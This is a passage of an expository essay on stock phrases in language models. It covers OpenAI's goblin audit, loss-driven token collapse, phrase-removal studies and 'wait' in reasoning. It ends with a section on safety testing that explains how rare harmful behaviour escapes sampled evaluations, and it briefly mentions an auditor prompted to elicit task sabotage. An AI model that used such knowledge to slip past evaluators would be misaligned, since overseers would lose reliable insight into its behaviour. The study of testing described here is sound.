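OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, the company tracked the rate of mentions over the course of training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

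Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by very different amounts. If 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of other answers mention goblins, doubling both rates adds ten percentage points to the first and a tenth of a point to the second. OpenAI also does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so something else could have raised both rates.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always included the word "Goblin", under one fixed system prompt at a time, then measured how often it mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training under a playful-mentor prompt, the habit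 was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

A quirk that a model learns under an unusual persona does not automatically spread far, and its spread depends partly on what the model learned before. Zhao and colleagues first trained models on goblins with no system prompt, then trained them to flatter users under other prompts. The flattery spread more widely than it did without the goblin stage, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. They suggest that training without a system prompt alters a default persona that the model draws on everywhere, and that it can pull other personas closer to the default.

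This is consistent with the Nerdy reward causing a little goblin use outside the Nerdy personality at first, and the habit spreading widely only once goblins reached OpenAI's general training data. But the experiment used SFT with a goblin in every example. OpenAI's model learned from a reward that responses mentioning goblins only sometimes earned, and the habit may spread differently in that setting.

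### From answers back to training data

OpenAI describes the next stage as a loop. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, and training on them makes the model even more likely to use the word.

A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

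Once a phrase is in the examples, removing the reward no longer removes it. Someone who compared only GPT-5.5's training stages might also see mentions of goblins jump during SFT and miss the earlier reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, which is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI did not train a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, though, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from them.

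As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request. Gizmodo noticed that the prompt contained the instruction twice. OpenAI later published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

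### Where the first goblins came from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. OpenAI's audit explains why mentions of goblins increased, but not why the model first wrote about them or why the Nerdy reward gave them higher scores.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI published its explanation, collected several guesses about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. This was nearly right, although OpenAI does not say whether the reward was based on human ratings. Commenters on the post pointed to programmers' slang. "Gremlin" is an old name for an unexplained fault, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome deep in the system who collects what the user types.

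Another candidate is a nickname. In September 2025, two months before the first check, Willison (2025) wrote on his programming blog, in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, that he had started calling the model his "Research Goblin". The timing is suggestive, but there is no evidence that the post influenced training. Slang seems to me a more likely source of the first few goblins than any single post, because a model would be trained on decades of technical writing that uses it, though slang does not explain the pigeons.

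The forum post also shows how easily a test can miss a habit like this. Its author asked five GPT models, ten times each, for a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. The author also asked the models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and goblins came up in two of 50 replies. The author took this as evidence that the habit was not an artefact of RLHF. But OpenAI had been seeing goblins in metaphors, often in playful answers, and a question about animals doesn't call for a metaphor. Arena, a site where users compare models, drew on much more traffic and confirmed the rise by plotting creature words across GPT models. It gave GPT-5.5 no instruction to avoid those words.

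### AI-typical wording on the web

OpenAI's loop runs inside one company, but phrases could also return to training data through the public web, if people post what models write and developers later train on those pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI writing is on the web. They used a program that detects AI writing to check 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

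They also counted some typical habits in those dated pages. The table gives uses per 10,000 words. The word list has 27 entries, including "delve", "testament" and "underscore".

| Period | Listed words | Em dashes | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 11.94 | 5.79 | 0.87 |
| Second half of 2023 | 21.42 | 4.20 | 1.88 |
| First half of 2024 | 25.66 | 5.32 | 1.90 |
| First half of 2025 | 24.79 | 6.30 | 2.52 |
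| First half of 2026 | 26.02 | 11.19 | 2.36 |

The listed words became more than twice as common, but two thirds of that rise came between the first two rows. The first row probably depends on few pages, because it covers only the months just after ChatGPT's release. From the second row on, the words rose by about a fifth. The list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", which can become more common for other reasons. Em dashes rose later and more steeply.

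Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and Pew Research Center warns in the study's methodology that those pages are not a random sample of the web. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which is roughly its false positive rate.

All of this concerns webpages. Bestvater and colleagues did not train a model on them, so any effect on later models is an inference. A rough calculation suggests its possible size. In the AI Brown corpus, people used "testament to" 7 times per million words and models 222 times. If models had written a tenth of a training set and people the rest, the phrase would appear about 28 times per million:

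0.1 × 222 + 0.9 × 7 = 28.5

A base model that learned this rate would use the phrase four times as often as people do, but only about an eighth as often as the models in that corpus. Something in later training, such as typicality bias, would still have to raise the rate. Reusing a model's answers as SFT examples does not dilute them with human text in this way.

Two other findings suggest that the web is not the main source of the style so far. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings. In every subject area, the base models' text shared more word-for-word passages with a large collection of human writing than the tuned models' text did, so later training evidently moved the models away from that collection's wording. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models have stopped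 using "delve" and "intricate", although both are on Pew's list and the words on that list, as a group, have stayed common online. Developers may have suppressed the two words on purpose, but a word can clearly spread across the web without coming back in the next models.

### Ranking well while writing nonsense

With goblins, a reward favoured the word that spread. Preference tuning can also drive a model to repeat a word that no reward favours and that may not even appear in the training answers. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found this in models that they trained to rank answers. (They are a different team from Li, Shi and colleagues, who studied anchor spans.)

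For two answers, their training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−β × (s₊ − s₋)))

Here s₊ and s₋ are the average log probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss depends only on the difference between them. If training lowers both by 15, the loss doesn't change, even though each token in both answers becomes, on average, about three million times less likely.

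The probability that those tokens lose must go to other tokens. A model computes every token's score from its final hidden state. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues compared these hidden states before and after training, and found that training had moved them in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and in both preferred and rejected answers. In four failed runs, this shared shift lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. It also raised one token's score far above the rest.

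In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B learned from 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each with four answers ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. On 600 new lists, it put the best answer first 99.5% of the time. When the researchers asked it to write, 96% of its samples were broken, and almost all of those repeated the fragment "textt". The original model had ranked that token among the least likely in its vocabulary.

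The researchers repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed, though some needed six times as much training. Twelve of the fourteen settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through the forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". The clearest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose text stayed nearly as fluent as before. Llama 2 collapsed onto an ordinary token, "Conf", when trained on general chat data, so collapse requires neither driving data nor a strange token.

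This collapse has a different cause from an ordinary loop, though the output looks the same. In an ordinary loop, a model's own repetition makes further repetition more likely. Here, the researchers measured the token's rising probability while the model read answers they had supplied, and the token became the most likely next one even after normal text.

### Adding, hiding and removing the shift

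Because the shift is a single set of numbers, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues could add it to a model or remove it. When they added it to an untrained copy of the base model, the same token took over on every test prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not have this effect. When they removed the part of the shift that pointed at that token, the model collapsed onto a different one. The collapse therefore comes from the shift as a whole, and the particular word is almost accidental.

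The learned shift also has to be strong enough. A token takes over only where the shift raises its score by more than the gap between it and the base model's top token. Half of the learned shift was enough to cause a collapse, but a quarter was too weak.

In another experiment, called centring, the researchers subtracted the shift from the hidden states before calculating the loss on rejected answers, so training could no longer make those answers less likely by enlarging the shift. In the main Llama 2 setting, the shift still grew, but it no longer pointed at a single token and the model did not collapse.

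Finally, they cancelled half of the shift's effect in the collapsed model while it wrote. On 60 prompts, the share of broken answers fell from 100% to 0%. The repaired model wrote normal text but still did not use the answer format it was supposed to learn. Together, these experiments give much stronger evidence of causation than the goblin audit, which compared answers after the fact.

### Why textbook DPO did not collapse

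Standard DPO did not collapse in any of these tests, even with three times the normal amount of training, because its push to separate the two answers fades at a much smaller gap in scores. In both losses, the push falls to about 1% of its starting strength once β times the gap reaches about 5. With per-token averages and β = 0.12, this happens at a gap of 5/0.12, or about 42 per token. Standard DPO sums the scores over the whole answer, so with β = 0.1 and an average answer of 182 tokens, it happens at 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token.

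The table compares losses on Llama-2-7B with the same chat data. SimPO is a published method that also averages over tokens but normally uses a larger β.

| Loss | Gap per token at which the push fades | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | With three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | not reported |
| The same, compared with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
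| SimPO, training all weights | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| Textbook DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

The second row shows that adding a frozen copy of the starting model to the per-token loss made no difference, so DPO's comparison with such a copy does not seem to be what protects it. SimPO's 0.7% understates its problems, because many of its samples were strings of unrelated words, which a count of repetitions misses.

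Most of these runs started from base models, whereas developers normally apply preference tuning after SFT. When the researchers trained SimPO from a public SFT model with its official settings, no token took over, although tripling the amount of training still made the answers worse. Most settings had only one training run, and every run used one of two datasets. The collapse is therefore a real risk with losses that push the model hard, but ordinary DPO does not cause it.

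### The origin test in both cases

By the origin test, the goblins came from both a reward and training data. OpenAI does not report that they helped, and a goblin metaphor does little to keep a long answer coherent. OpenAI also does not report whether answer quality changed once the goblins were gone, so its account supports the reward explanation without directly testing the coherence explanation.

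"Textt" has also been traced to a cause in training, and it plainly destroys coherence. But it fits the reward explanation only loosely, because no rater preferred it and no reward favoured it. Most of the single tokens that took over in the driving experiments never occurred in the training text. They spread because the loss did almost nothing to prevent it. Training can therefore produce a repeated word that it was not meant to favour.

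Neither case establishes what anchor spans do, because "goblin" is a stock phrase and "textt" is a loop. The shift in *ECHO* is nearly the same at every position and for every prompt, so it could not by itself produce one sentence at the start of an answer about Python and a different one at the end.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found that textbook DPO and even plain SFT also produce a shift, though a weaker one that doesn't cause a collapse. This weaker shift might still help explain stock phrases. Raising a rare token's score by 2 multiplies its odds by about seven, which readers might notice long before the text broke down. Researchers could check whether the words a tuned model overuses, such as "delve", are among those its shift raises most.

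Odd phrases are also more likely to be investigated. OpenAI looked into goblins because they were out of place. A transition that helped a model keep to its plan would read as normal writing, so nobody would have complained about it. Even if someone traced such a transition to a reward, they would still have to remove it to find out whether the answers got worse.

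## What happens when stock phrases are removed

OpenAI filtered mentions of goblins out of its training data but did not report whether ChatGPT's answers got better or worse. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the effect of removal in *Antislop*, where they suppressed thousands of stock phrases in machine-written fiction and had other models judge the stories.

### Finding the phrases

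"Slop" is their word for phrasing that a model overuses so heavily that readers recognise it as machine-written. To find it, they had each model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit, and calculated for every word and short phrase

ratio = frequency in the model's stories / frequency in human writing

The human frequencies came from a general word list, Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. The researchers dropped small common words before counting phrases, so "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper". In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent as in human writing, and the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent. Ratios this large mostly reflect how rare the phrase or name is in the human texts. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times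 in response to 96 prompts.

Many models overuse some of the same phrases. Of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues compared, 69% had "voice barely whisper" among their 40 most overused three-word phrases.

Most of the top-ranked stock phrases describe a voice, a look or a smell. Removing such a description from a story can leave the plot intact. The idea that stock phrases help keep a long text coherent is most plausible for phrases that organise the text, such as transitions. So even a clear result on fiction doesn't show what would happen to an explanation or an argument.

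### Taking a phrase back

The simplest way to suppress a phrase is to forbid its opening token, but this blocks too much. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", forbidding "cat" also rules out every other word that begins with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's opening token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability is

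p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a total ban).

At lower strengths, a phrase can remain if nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099. The sampler also discards any candidate with less than a tenth of the leading one's probability, so "mural" drops out and the model writes "tapestry" anyway. This is sensible for users, but it keeps the uses that would be hardest to replace, so the results at full strength are the ones that matter for a removal test.

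All this backtracking is slow. It cut the speed of generation by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

### Retraining one token at a time

To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues trained the model itself to avoid the banned phrases. Each time the sampler backtracks, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and the plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

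Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), trains the model only on that choice. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If Δ is an alternative's logit minus the rejected token's, the loss for that alternative is

ln(1 + exp(m − Δ))

and its weight shrinks to zero as Δ reaches the margin m. With the default margin of 2, training stops pushing once the alternative is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. Two further penalties keep the logits near their original values. The one on uninvolved tokens is strict, while the one on the rejected token and its alternatives leaves them some room to move.

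DPO can learn from the same records. However, it raises only one alternative per example and has no cut-off at a margin.

### Scores for short and long stories

At full strength, the sampler removed every one of more than 8,000 patterns from Gemma's stories, and GPT-5 rated the results slightly higher than the originals. The table shows the results when Paech and colleagues instead trained Gemma to avoid the patterns. GPT-5 scored the short stories out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long ones, which ran to about 30,000 tokens over several turns.

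| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in banned patterns | Short stories | Long stories | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
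| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed about 90% of the patterns, and short-story quality fell by less than 1%. If the coherence explanation is right, quality should fall most in long stories. The long-story score fell by 7% with 2,000 patterns and by 4% with 4,000, but rose by 2% with 8,000.

The missing phrases probably didn't cause the two falls. The same two versions also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where stock phrases from fiction can hardly matter. Their accuracy dropped from 59.0% to 55.9% and 56.5%, while the version trained on 8,000 patterns scored 59.2%. The three versions rank in the same order on long stories as on MMLU, which suggests that some training runs did slightly more general damage than others.

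Long-story scores also changed little for two other models, each trained to avoid 1,000 patterns. Mistral Small lost 89% of the patterns, and its score rose from 56.0 to 58.4. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 36.8 to 35.6, but the researchers retrained only its output layer because the model was so easily damaged, and it kept a third of the patterns.

Nobody in this study scored the sampler's own output at 30,000 tokens, so the long stories come only from models that still used some of the phrases. The turns may also have helped, since each new prompt gives the model a fresh starting point.

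### Why the damage from other methods proves little

Forbidding the opening tokens of 8,000 patterns lowered the short-story score to 28. The sampler removed the same phrases with no loss, so the drop came from the other words that the ban blocked rather than from the loss of the phrases.

The damage from DPO has a similar explanation. The DPO model was trained on the same examples as the FTPO model and lost fewer of the phrases, yet the long stories it wrote scored far worse. When Paech and colleagues constrained DPO to keep the model closer to the original, it still removed 75% of the patterns, and quality fell by less than 1%.

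Removing FTPO's safeguards also damaged the model's writing. Without the cut-off at a margin, suppression reached 98%, but the short-story score fell to 20 and stories broke down into single repeated words. Without the penalty on the rejected token and its alternatives, suppression was 95% and the score was 40. The ordinary 2,000-pattern version removed nearly as many phrases, 92%, but scored 69. The scores differed because of how far training pushed the logits, much as in the collapse onto "textt".

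### What the judges could see

GPT-5 marked each short story on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, but Paech and colleagues report only the combined score. A better mark for repetition could therefore mask a small fall in coherence. The score could also be biased against stories without stock phrases, since Peng and colleagues found that judge models can favor a stock construction even where nothing calls for it. Paech and colleagues call for the evaluation to be repeated with human raters.

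A larger problem is that the removal test replaces stock phrases instead of deleting them. "Nadia" names a character as well as "Elara" does, and a heart that pounds conveys the same emotion as one that hammers against ribs. The sampler is designed to find such replacements, and the training pipeline can run extra rounds to catch new phrases that become overused after the originals are removed. The results are good evidence that a story doesn't need the particular wording, but they can't show that it would work with nothing in its place.

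### Turning down "not X but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* tests the removal of the "not X but Y" family of constructions, which at least has a role in argument. It also compares three sizes of Claude with people, genre by genre. The table gives uses per 10,000 words of English.

| Genre | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
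| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

The models used the construction twice as often as people in speeches and much less often in informal answers. This would be odd if the models relied on it to keep a text on course, because an answer to a technical question needs to stay on course as much as a speech does. It seems more likely that the models learned that speeches should sound this way.

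The samples are small, however, with only 17 to 28 model passages per genre. Neither of the two clearest differences would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres at once. The human speeches, essays and stories date mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The counting program is also unreliable on human text. In a check of its Italian version, only 17% of the cases it flagged in human writing were real corrections, against 82% in model writing, so the true human rates may be lower than those reported.

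In 72 Italian texts, a one-line prompt instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction cut the construction's rate from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in arguments. Human rates in Italian were about 14 in speeches and 12 in arguments. The rate in promotional text fell by about half, but with so few texts the drop could be due to chance.

The essay also describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user can attach to a model and turn up or down. One adapter, trained by supervised fine-tuning on 797 plainly worded passages, cut the rate of the construction in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 75.4 to 1.7. At three-quarters strength, the rate in arguments was 12.3, almost exactly the human figure, but at one-quarter strength the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0. An earlier attempt with DPO raised the overall rate from 60.3 to 68.9.

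These experiments measured only how often the construction appeared. The outputs looked coherent on informal inspection, but nobody scored their coherence or checked whether they still made the same points. The construction is evidently easy to remove, but the experiments don't show whether removing it makes the outputs worse.

### "Wait" and errors in reasoning

Models that reason at length have their own stock phrases, such as "wait, let me reconsider". These are more likely than other stock phrases to help the model reason. Once the model has written "wait", it conditions on the word, which in its training data usually came before a second look.

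In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write "wait" more often after an error. They gave a model the correct opening steps of a solution, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. The Olmo 3 base model wrote it after 47% of the faulty openings and 20% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures were 74% and 25%. "Wait" is therefore some evidence of an error, unlike a phrase that turns up regardless of context, though it also often appears when there is no error.

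A word can accompany a check without causing it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's hidden states just before "wait" that influence whether the model starts again, recalls a fact or double-checks. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), the word often appears near a sudden rise in the probability of the answer. It sometimes comes before the rise and sometimes after, in which case it can't have caused the rise.

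### Adding the word

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues added "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems. This also made the model write more reasoning, so the word itself may not account for the whole gain.

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from a similar method, which gives the model extra words such as "So" and "Hmm". At the same token limits on grade-school problems, the ordinary model stopped improving beyond 1,024 tokens, while the model given extra words kept improving. On AIME 2024, the model given extra words was slightly behind at some limits and pulled ahead only after 6,144 tokens.

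Other studies found little benefit from adding "Wait". In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), it sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, but usually left the answer unchanged. On some problems the model switched back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that forcing a model to continue this way added more than 2,500 tokens per problem at the largest limit, but accuracy had already levelled off at much smaller limits.

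One added "wait" can also lead to many more. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, inserted "wait" into 100 answers that had not contained it. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" was about 100 times higher than before. This self-conditioning can fill a chain of reasoning with the word even when a single check would have been enough.

### Suppressing the word

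The suppression experiments conflict more sharply. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words in several large models. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked a different list of words in two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table gives both papers' results on mathematics; GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems.

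| Study | Model | Test | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
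| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% |

QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy when stock phrases were removed, and its reasoning was 16% shorter on AIME 2024 and 31% shorter on AIME 2025. Ding and colleagues likewise found that penalising such words barely changed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500, and the model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per answer.

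Qian and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics fell substantially when they blocked the words that coincided with peaks in information about the correct answer. Blocking the same number of other tokens made little difference. However, the blocked words included everyday connectives such as "So" and "Therefore", which are hard to avoid in a proof. The comparison may also be unfair, because most tokens in a model's vocabulary are rare, and blocking a random selection of them would seldom affect a solution.

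Yu and colleagues used a better control, blocking ordinary words about as frequent as "wait" and the other reflective words on their list. Blocking the ordinary words did more harm on all four tests and in both models.

The strongest evidence that the words serve a purpose comes from smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. When Wang and colleagues blocked the words, these models lost more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on the harder AIME 2025. On an easier competition, they did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model, which had learned through reinforcement learning. The coherence explanation predicts a loss that grows with difficulty. But the two kinds of model differed in size as well as training. The ban also covered any token that contained a listed word, so some of the loss may be collateral damage of the kind that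 token bans cause in fiction.

Length limits complicate all of these comparisons. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, so shortening the reasoning can raise accuracy even if it removes some useful checks. Yu and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. When Ding and colleagues penalised the words, the share of failures due to excessive checking or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37%.

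Models also keep checking their work when words such as "wait" are blocked. One model that couldn't use "wait" wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its answer. These experiments therefore have the same limit as the ones on fiction.

### Models that never learned to write "wait"

Another test of whether a phrase is necessary is to look at models that never acquired it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 43 percentage points, and the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. None of the other openers on their list, such as "hmm" or "let me check", replaced it.

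In another experiment, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 512 solutions full of the word "wait" used it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did not use the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%. Repeating the experiment with a longer output limit ruled out pressure to write shorter answers as the cause of the word's disappearance.

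In Olmo 3, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.0 per 1,000 tokens during a late phase of base training that included worked reasoning, and reached 4.9 by the end of base training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to that base model then raised it to 12.4, using a reward for correct answers that took no account of wording. The same kind of reward erased the word in another model, which is hard to explain if "wait" is either essential or useless for getting the answer right.

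A model may depend on a phrase that the task doesn't require. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to check their work from examples in which "wait" introduced the check, and they did worse on hard problems without the word. Ugljanin, a singer Lord studied, had a similar difficulty when none of his formulas fitted "telegraph". Removing a phrase from a trained model shows whether that model relies on it, but researchers have to train a model without the phrase to find out whether the task needs it.

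### A removal test for anchor spans

Neither these experiments nor Li and colleagues' own study removed anchor spans, the long strings that recur across many answers to one prompt. When Paech and colleagues compared models, they required each phrase to come from at least three different prompts, which would exclude most anchor spans.

The backtracking sampler would suit such a test. Researchers could collect a hundred answers to a prompt, find the stock phrases, and ban them in a new set. They would check whether the model skipped points, repeated them or put them out of order, particularly late in the answer. As a control, they could make the sampler backtrack just as often at other places, since the interruptions alone might make the answers worse.

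The model would probably paraphrase the removed phrases, so the test needs another condition that also blocks paraphrases, for example by rejecting any sentence that announces the next point. If the answers became incoherent only in that condition, long answers would need signposts but not fixed wording. If they became incoherent when only the exact phrases were removed, the wording itself would have the role that Li and colleagues attribute to it.

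## What repeated phrasing means for oversight

Oversight includes testing models, reading their outputs and judging their training, whether people or tools do it. Repeated phrasing affects all of this. Most of the practical advice is the same whether the phrases help a model stay coherent or only reflect what training rewarded. Which explanation is right matters most to an auditor who wants to use a phrase as evidence about a reward.

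### Finding rare behaviour

Testers often sample many answers to one prompt to see whether a model ever does something harmful. If each answer has a probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, a tester has only a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour in a hundred answers and needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance. The formula assumes independent samples. Separately sampled answers to a fixed prompt are independent even when they look alike, just as tosses of a heavily biased coin are.

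Narrowing a model's outputs changes p, the probability that an answer shows a given behaviour. Typicality bias, for example, raises the starting model's probabilities to a power. With an exponent of 1.5, a behaviour that the starting model shows in 1% of its answers drops to about 0.1%. The chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred answers falls from 63% to about 10%. The model has become safer on that prompt, but on a prompt where 90% of answers already showed the behaviour, the same exponent raises the share to 96%. Sampling the first prompt more would not reveal this, so testers have to vary their prompts.

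In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured what extra samples add. They gave two models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of safety tests, and sampled responses to each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in another.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
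| Unsafe answers, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

Five samples were enough to estimate the overall rate, but they missed at least half of the prompts that failed in the longer run. Some of the extra failures may be errors by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers and had far more chances to be wrong in that run.

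According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 samples. That works for common failures, but if the true rate is 0.1%, 50 samples contain no failure 95% of the time, so the estimate usually settles at zero.

Failures cluster on similar prompts, so testers can choose new prompts that resemble those on which the model has already failed. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts on which Qwen had not failed in five samples by their similarity to prompts on which it had. In the longer run, Qwen was 2.4 times as likely to fail on the most similar tenth as on the average prompt. Testers can also vary the pressure on the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran an automated auditor with and without instructing it to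 get the model to sabotage its task.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't have to wait for a rare answer to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a specific harmful output. Much of the risk came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The highest probability, p, rose predictably with the number of prompts, and each tenfold increase in prompts reduced −ln p by roughly the same factor.

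Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the output with probability one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability one in 10,000. If p is the worst prompt's probability, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, so the worst of those should produce the output about 1.7% of the time. For two Claude models and their base versions, such forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

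This arithmetic is the same under both explanations because it depends on how likely a behaviour is, not on why the model's outputs are narrow.

### When answers agree

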